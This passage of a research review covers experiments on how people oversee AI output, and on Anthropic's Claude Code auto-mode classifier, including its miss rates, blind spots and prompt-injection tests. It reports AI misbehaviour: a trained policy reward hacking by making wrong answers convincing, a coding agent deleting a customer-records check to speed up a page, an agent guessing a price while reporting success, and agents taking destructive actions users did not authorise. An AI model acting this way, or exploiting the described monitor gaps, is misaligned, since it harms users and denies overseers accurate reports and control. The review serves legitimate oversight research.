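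Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general preferences, using a newer model and a reward model that could both read the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, it learned little, although its accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. The new model and prompting therefore explain part of the difference, but access to the full stories explains most of the gain in accuracy.

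The original team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full stories either. But the paper doesn't mention the restriction, and the judges in that earlier work had other aids. The problem was milder in the programming experiment, where about a third of the prompts lost text.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three training set-ups and none of the human ratings. They agree that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products optimized for users' feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o after its April 2025 update, covered in a later section, is the best-known example of a model too eager to please its users.

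Their review doesn't overturn the measurements of the raters. People who had the story, a few minutes to read it and a bonus for being right still accepted about two-thirds of the trained models' wrong answers. But the review does raise doubt about whether normal training would produce such models. In the original set-up, the reward model had no way to recognize a correct answer, so the policy could increase its reward only by sounding convincing. When the full story was available, correct answers earned higher rewards.

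The same situation could arise without a programming mistake if the work is too long or too difficult for whoever supplies the reward to check. Neither the original experiment nor the repeat tested that case. Testing it would require human raters and a policy that could find the right answer when they couldn't.

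## Experiments on people who review AI output

The coding agent described earlier made a web page faster by removing the check that stops customers from seeing each other's records. To catch this, a reviewer has to read the lines that matter instead of skimming the summary (attention) and understand what the deleted check was for (knowledge). The reviewer also needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as the result of logging in as a second customer (independent information), time to get that evidence, and the authority to refuse the change.

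Most experiments on reviewers test one or two of these conditions. None of the experiments below varied the reviewers' authority. Participants could reject anything they saw without consequences for themselves, unlike a developer whose employer has ordered staff to double their output, so reviewers at work may do worse.

### Attention: teachers and wrong grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) planted an error that was about as easy to find as possible. They showed each of 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. The researchers told a random subset of the teachers that the suggestion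 came from a colleague and the rest that it came from an AI system. Each teacher then entered their own grade.

The suggestion was always three points off. The table shows how far the teachers' own grades were from the fair one, on average:

| Suggested grade | Fair grade | Remaining error, colleague | Remaining error, AI | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, too harsh | 8 | 1.39 points | 1.59 points | +0.30 |
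| 5, too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points | −0.11 |

The widely reported figure of 22% comes from the first row. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and personal characteristics, the researchers estimated that the AI label added 0.302 points to the remaining error, which is 22% of 1.386. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

The paper reports only average distances, so the 22% is not a share of teachers. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a summary from one author's university, describes the AI label as reducing the likelihood of correction, but the averages don't show this. More teachers may have left the 5 alone, or the same number may have raised it by less.

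The label also mattered less than the suggestion itself. Even when the harsh grade supposedly came from a colleague, teachers who had the marked answers in front of them left almost half of the error in place. No group graded the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggested 5 and how much from teachers weighing the answers differently. The stakes were low, since the grades affected no real students and the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity.

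For lenient grades, the difference between the labels was not statistically significant. Its 95% interval, −0.63 to +0.41 points, was wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh grades. However, a combined analysis found that the AI label's effect differed significantly between the harsh and lenient versions.

The AI label had the largest effect on humanities teachers (0.53 points), teachers who rated themselves as good with technology (0.49), those under 51 (0.46) and those with a postgraduate degree (0.44). The effect was small and not statistically significant among science and mathematics teachers, those less confident with technology, older teachers and those with only a bachelor's degree. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap.

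Why the teachers deferred is less clear. The researchers suggest that strictness made the AI look competent, and estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the effect and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares total more than 100%, so they overlap. The teachers also gave the ratings after entering their grades. They rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust hadn't made the teachers more vigilant.

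The teachers' deference is an example of automation bias. EU law requires providers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of this bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The trial didn't test such a warning, but the teachers' general wariness of AI didn't protect them from it.

### Independent information: checking an agent's work on the web

Unlike the teachers, who had the marked answers, someone checking an AI agent often has little besides the agent's own record of what it did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and shows its plan, actions and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

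In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer.

The second study compared three ways of summarizing the agent's work. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Participants did different tasks with each format, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

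For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Participants judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong. In the table below, Hedges' g is the difference measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large.

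| Measure | Standard display | New interface | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

With so few people, only the last interval excludes zero, and only just. The gain in accuracy was two verdicts, from 35 correct out of 48 to 37. The catch rate, calculated from the published averages, was 13 out of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the two extra correct verdicts came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

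The new interface made the agent's account easier to read but added almost no evidence from outside it. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand and followed the agent's record even where it was wrong, so if the agent had falsely reported meeting a requirement, participants saw a green check mark beside that requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the check marks contributed to the false confidence. Participants could also open a browser, and many used one to redo the task themselves, which may have narrowed the difference in results between the two interfaces.

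### Knowledge and time: finding bugs in an agent's code

Programmers can get independent evidence by running the code, if they know what to test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. Two of the six solutions were correct, two failed an automated check, and two had a silent defect that the check missed. Participants were told that the check covered only basic functionality.

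Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases in which they handed over the defective code.

Most participants did check the code. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's solution ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again wouldn't reveal this, and neither would a test with a canceled charge. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

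| Stage reached | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required automated test | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss was between the first two stages, where people reran an example or asked the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five cases, a participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realize it.

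Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This doesn't prove that more time would have helped on the failed tasks, because fixing a defect also takes time. People who succeeded spent a larger share of the task not typing, 62% compared with 43%, which fits with stopping to read and think. Counting clicks and keystrokes would therefore be a poor way to measure how carefully someone reviewed.

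Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the visible failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

Practice and feedback were more clearly associated with success. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They ran additional checks about as often as before but chose and interpreted them better. Their confidence hardly changed. Every participant got feedback, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

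Professional developers take similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) found that developers use ad hoc practices to supervise coding agents, from configuration and planning through verification. Mitchell and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that study, cite it for two of these shortcuts: treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests.

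### Expertise: radiologists and wrong suggestions

The best-known experiment with professional reviewers is a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. The radiologists believed the scores came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggested scores were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

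| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group of radiologists misread more than half of the cases. These figures don't show how well the radiologists would have read the same images without AI, and in everyday use they might stop trusting an AI that was wrong in 30% of cases.

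In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, both with and without AI. In some of the scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

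AI can also raise a reviewer's confidence without changing the diagnosis. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* covers radiology residents who reassessed mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. When they changed the BI-RADS score, that reason was about as common as the AI having flagged something they had missed.

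Medical training doesn't always help people review AI output. DHInsights, a trade publication, reports on experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors saw an AI's classification of patients and the results of a treatment. In one experiment, patients healed equally often with and without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice that it made no difference. They did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study.

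### When a person and an AI together do better than either alone

Adding a reviewer can make an accurate AI system worse. If the AI is right with probability a, and the reviewer catches a share c of its errors but wrongly overturns a share f of its correct answers, then

combined accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)c,

provided that overturning a wrong answer always leads to the right one. The review improves on the AI only if a is below c / (c + f).

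In the third Magentic-UI study, reviewers using the standard display caught 54% of wrong answers and rejected 8% of right ones, though the 8% is rough because it rests on two mistakes. At these rates, the threshold above which review lowers accuracy is 0.54 / 0.62, or about 87%. If an AI answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, the reviewer fixes 162 errors and introduces 56, which raises the number of right answers from 700 to 806. If it answers 900 correctly, the reviewer fixes 54 errors and introduces 72, which lowers the number from 900 to 882. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake.

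*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07). Combinations tended to outperform both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse than the better of the two on decision tasks, but their relative performance was significantly better on tasks that involved creating something.

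Most of these experiments tested AI systems older than today's. If the pattern still holds, better AI will make it harder for a person and an AI together to beat the AI alone. The average result also doesn't apply to every review arrangement. A reviewer who only stops dangerous actions may be worth having even if they also stop some harmless ones, because allowing a dangerous action does more harm than stopping a harmless one.

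A follow-up, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 studies behind this kind of result and found that most gave participants little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. Human–AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the two alone when participants received both the AI's explanations and feedback on outcomes, and to fall short of it when they received explanations without feedback. The studies also differed in other ways, so an experiment that varies the feedback directly is needed to test whether feedback made the difference. The pattern does fit the coding experiment, where people did better after seeing their results. Reviewers at work may never get feedback on which of their approvals were mistakes.

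Results in health care are similarly mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

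Radiologists can also make mistakes by trusting an AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. On average, the context improved their performance, but the predictions didn't. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as statistically independent of their own reading.

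To see why the second mistake matters, suppose a radiologist and an AI both start from even odds of disease, and each arrives at odds of 4 to 1. If their evidence were independent, the combined odds would be 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. But if both are reacting to the same shadow on the X-ray, the odds should stay near 4 to 1, or 80%. The AI doesn't have context such as the patient's symptoms, which may be why that context helped.

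In the 2023 version of the study, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless training or design can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. That requires knowing in advance which cases each handles better.

### AI critics and debate as aids to human judges

An AI critic, like the one in debate training, can also point out possible errors to a human reviewer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Contractors inserted bugs into model-written code and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. The researchers trained a critic on this data with RLHF.

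On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critic's comments to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, but it also invented bugs. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so in the formula above, they lowered f without changing c much. The combination was better than the critic alone because people could reject false objections even when they wouldn't have found the real bugs themselves.

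In a debate, two experts argue for opposing answers and a judge who knows less decides between them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues tested this with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). The debaters had read a long story, while the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from it. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

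Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time when they had only the question. AI judges that also lacked the story were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% with only the question. People judged these debates better, though the AI judges are now more than two years old.

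Both experiments gave the judge quotations from the story as independent information, and Khan and colleagues' system automatically marked those that appeared in the text. An opponent could also quote a passage that the other side had left out. These judges were in a much better position than the Magentic-UI reviewers, who mainly saw one account of the work.

Debate hasn't always helped. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people written arguments for two answers, followed by counterarguments. These people were no more accurate than people who didn't see the arguments. The positive results also come from reading comprehension, where a text settles which answer is right, so they are weaker evidence about questions that depend on a professional's judgment or on values.

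### Loss of skill

Reviewing may also gradually weaken the knowledge it depends on. Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation* made this argument about industrial control systems. Automation takes over routine work and leaves the operator to monitor the system and handle the cases it can't. Those cases are the hardest, but the operator now has a weaker sense of what the system is doing and less practice, which declines further as the system becomes more reliable.

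The most direct recent evidence comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centers in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps. They compared examinations that doctors performed without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

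The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop. It doesn't show whether the doctors had lost the skill or were just looking less carefully without the AI, or whether the drop would last. It also measured how well doctors found polyps on their own, not how well they noticed the AI's mistakes, although doctors who miss more polyps unaided will probably also miss more of those the AI overlooks.

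### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, claiming that overseeing them weakens the skills it requires. They argue that people who delegate work to an agent get less practice at evaluating evidence and lose track of what the agent is doing, and that approval fatigue makes this worse. They add that people who learn a task with an agent from the start may never acquire the skill to check the agent's work.

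They also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easy-to-skim summaries and developers use those approvals as evidence of success. Training then produces more outputs of that kind, which give the next reviewer even less reason to look closely.

Their paper draws on existing research rather than a new experiment, and the support for its claims varies. Several of the experiments above show that people miss errors in AI output while feeling confident. Observational evidence from colonoscopy supports the claim that people lose skill. The coding experiment is weak evidence that a single correct result can reduce scrutiny. But over a few hours, and with feedback, its participants became better at finding defects, which is the opposite of what that claim implies. None of the experiments with agents followed the same reviewers for weeks or months, so they can't show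 whether people get worse at overseeing an agent over that time.

The feedback loop, in which reviewers tire, approve more output and thereby shape the next model, is the least tested part. The experiments with human raters in the previous section suggest that training can make wrong answers more convincing when they earn the same reward as right ones, but no experiment covered here has run the whole loop.

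Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorize while the plan is still in progress. The coding experiment somewhat supports the objection, but only where people learn what they missed.

They suggest that developers could have reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's, require explicit verification before consequential steps, or group related actions so that people can judge them together. Organizations could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, have them regularly do the task without AI, and make sure that nobody reviews work whose approval benefits them. The last measure comes closest to addressing the reviewer's authority to refuse, since a reviewer with a production target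 has a reason not to refuse.

These remedies have different amounts of evidence behind them. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier research on making people think before they accept a suggestion, and acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. They haven't tested the full set of measures on people who oversee agents. They think better explanations alone are unlikely to be enough, because people rarely study them closely and the explanations can be wrong.

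One proposal is to measure the problem by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many an organization's reviewers catch. This catch rate is the same measure that researchers compute for AI judges. A small test gives an imprecise estimate. A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has an estimated catch rate of 60%, with a 95% interval of about 36% to 81%. The choice of errors also matters, since participants in the coding experiment fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. Planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones would overstate the reviewers' catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff.

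## A direct comparison of human approval and an automated check in a coding agent

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 people were each shown requests that included a planted dangerous command, and the same commands were then given to an automated check. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on the user's computer.

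In its manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model, called the classifier, approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. According to Anthropic's documentation, *permission modes*, it is now the default on every plan for terminal and VS Code sessions.

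### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read files and edit most files inside the project without a check, and it can run commands that match a narrow rule the user has written, such as one for running the tests. Most other shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to the classifier.

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the classifier's two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it would block, it looks at the same material again and reasons before deciding. Anthropic measured the effect of each stage on three sets of actions:

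| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first would have blocked. It therefore lowers the false alarm rate from about 850 actions in 10,000 to 40, but it also releases some dangerous actions.

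The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of earlier commands. In the debate experiments described above, a model in training learned to fill its solutions with text that influenced the judge. The agent's explanations can't influence the classifier this way because it never receives them, and neither can instructions hidden in a web page the agent has read.

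Because of this restriction, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks a job from a list, the classifier can't check the list to see whose job it is. Anthropic also tried giving the classifier only the commands. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Users can also approve a blocked action, or write a rule that makes Claude Code always ask before running a certain command.

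Auto mode would probably have allowed the agent's edit that sped up a web page by deleting the check on customer records, because the edit changed a file inside the project. Manual mode would have shown the user the edit, but in auto mode the problem would have to be found later. By default, the classifier blocks deployments to a live site and stops the agent from merging code that no human has approved. The experiment below compares people and the classifier on dangerous commands, so it doesn't show which is better at spotting a bad edit.

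### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew that it was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but the dangerous command never ran.

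The testers refused it in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other let through, so the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

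If either the tester or the classifier could stop a command, together they would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. Adding human review to the classifier therefore raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or 5.2%. At their overall catch rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16. They refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked. Like the panels of AI judges discussed earlier, the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same things.

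The table also shows that an agreement study could be misleading here. The testers and the classifier gave the same verdict on 247 commands, or 23%, with a kappa of about 0.02. The commands were dangerous by design, so the testers were wrong in nearly all of the disagreements, but a researcher who used their decisions as gold labels would conclude that the classifier was useless.

The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would predict this decline, which also fits *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), in which approval of agent-written code rose by 14.5 points as 400 reviewers gained experience. But testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others, since people who quickly approve everything get through more prompts.

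Fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because the testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on. If these figures hold for real work, breaks and shorter sessions would at best get a reviewer back to catching about 17% of dangerous commands.

### What the testers' 13.6% can't show

Anthropic sells Claude Code and had already decided to promote auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had little reason to refuse a command, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad command could have damaged only a test environment. Some may have recognized the danger and approved the command anyway to get on with the task. A developer whose own files are at risk might be more careful. On the other hand, the commands should have been easier to catch than most real mistakes, because they were clearly dangerous and the testers knew they were being evaluated.

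The planted commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch. They were unrelated to the tester's request, so the classifier didn't have to decide whether a vague request covered them. The results cover only dangerous commands, so they give catch rates but no false alarm rates, and a reviewer who refused every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also points out that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they review, because if 3% of requests are bad, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, and so does someone who refuses 3% at random. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Auto-review, the automated reviewer in OpenAI's rival coding agent Codex, approved 99.1% of real requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex can work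 freely. Auto-review also denied 90.3% of overreaching actions in a synthetic test.

People's settings are better evidence that they don't want to review every action. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that automatic approval by the user contributed to 80. For these users, the alternative to a classifier is often no check at all, which strengthens the case for auto mode.

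Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and also judged how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm scoring 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

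This comparison is more realistic than the experiment, but it can't separate the effect of the mode from other differences. Users chose their own mode, and some may have chosen manual approval because their work was risky.

The rates are also hard to compare because they are percentages of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 manual sessions and 10,000 auto mode sessions, and 12 of each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 190 of the manual sessions and 500 of the auto mode ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 12 / 190 = 6.3% and 12 / 500 = 2.4%. Auto mode would look more than twice as good even though the two modes were equally safe. These counts are invented, because Anthropic published only the percentages. The model that did the grading may also miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, which would make auto mode look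 safer than it is.

Anthropic's results on prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a file or web page hijack an agent, are only limited evidence of the classifier's effectiveness. The testing company Trajectory Labs made 720 attack attempts, and none succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But with the permission checks switched off, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so most of the protection in that test must have come from the models themselves.

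The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation. In his example of an attack that might get through, a software package's instructions tell the agent to download some files before running the tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it fetches steals data.

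### Actions the user didn't quite ask for

The classifier looks worse in Anthropic's March report, which evaluated it on 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorized. It missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR", meaning tidy a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier would identify this as destructive but treat the request as permission. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

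People may do better at this kind of decision because they know what they meant. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward, so people had caught at least some of them in time. Anthropic says the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The set is biased because it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since March. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic cases, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the user's environment. These were deliberate attacks, so they don't show whether the classifier has become better at judging consent. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test of the earlier version, found much higher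 miss rates when requests were deliberately ambiguous.

Even with a false alarm rate of only 0.4%, most of the classifier's blocks may be mistakes. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. If each block interrupted users, they would soon learn that the warnings are usually wrong. Having the agent try another approach first avoids many of these interruptions.

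### Who has the final say

In the calculation above, a command went through only if both the tester and the classifier allowed it. Developers could instead have the classifier flag risky actions and a person decide whether to allow them. If people reviewed flagged commands no more carefully than Anthropic's testers did, this system would stop only the 137 commands that both rejected, or 13%. A warning would probably make people more careful, but it is unclear how much.

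*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides some evidence from 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks. The other seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

Some participants approved or rejected every action themselves. For others, an AI model approved the actions it judged acceptable and sent the rest to the participant.

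| | Person decides on everything | Model screens first |
|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% |
| Necessary actions completed | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 |
| Average time spent on decisions | 142 s | 120 s |

The model flagged all 7 overreaching actions and 3 of the 11 necessary ones. Blocking everything it flagged would have stopped all the overreach, but also those three necessary actions. Asking participants to decide let most of the necessary actions go ahead, but they also approved 46% of the overreach the model had flagged.

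Yan also had a third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions, and approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were then asked about. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who decided on everything. Some of its members joined after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

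People in Yan's study refused far more often than Anthropic's testers did. They answered at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and had just been asked which kinds of action they would want an assistant to take. Some may also have approved actions because they wanted them, as a traveler might want $12 insurance they hadn't requested. The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat 13.6% as a fixed limit on how much people can catch.

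### What the prompt shows

The classifier's lead may come partly from the way coding agents ask for permission. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most production prompts show a raw command on a single line, which gives the reviewer very little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

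*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much better people do with more information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoice data into a file and later asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient and file name look fine, and the request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

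Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them dangerous, using one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
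| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% with the short description to 76% with the last display, and decisions took about twice as long. Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer dangerous approvals to 3.8 points more. The best display didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps.

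Reviewers at work would probably do worse than these volunteers, who saw dangerous requests half the time and had only 12 decisions to make. However, Anthropic compared its classifier with people using the ordinary permission prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how large the difference would have been if the prompt had explained what the command would do.

### A model of limited reviewer capacity

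Better prompts take longer to read, so a reviewer can handle fewer of them. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when a system sends a reviewer too many. In the model, a reviewer is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse. The chance of judging request number ℓ properly is

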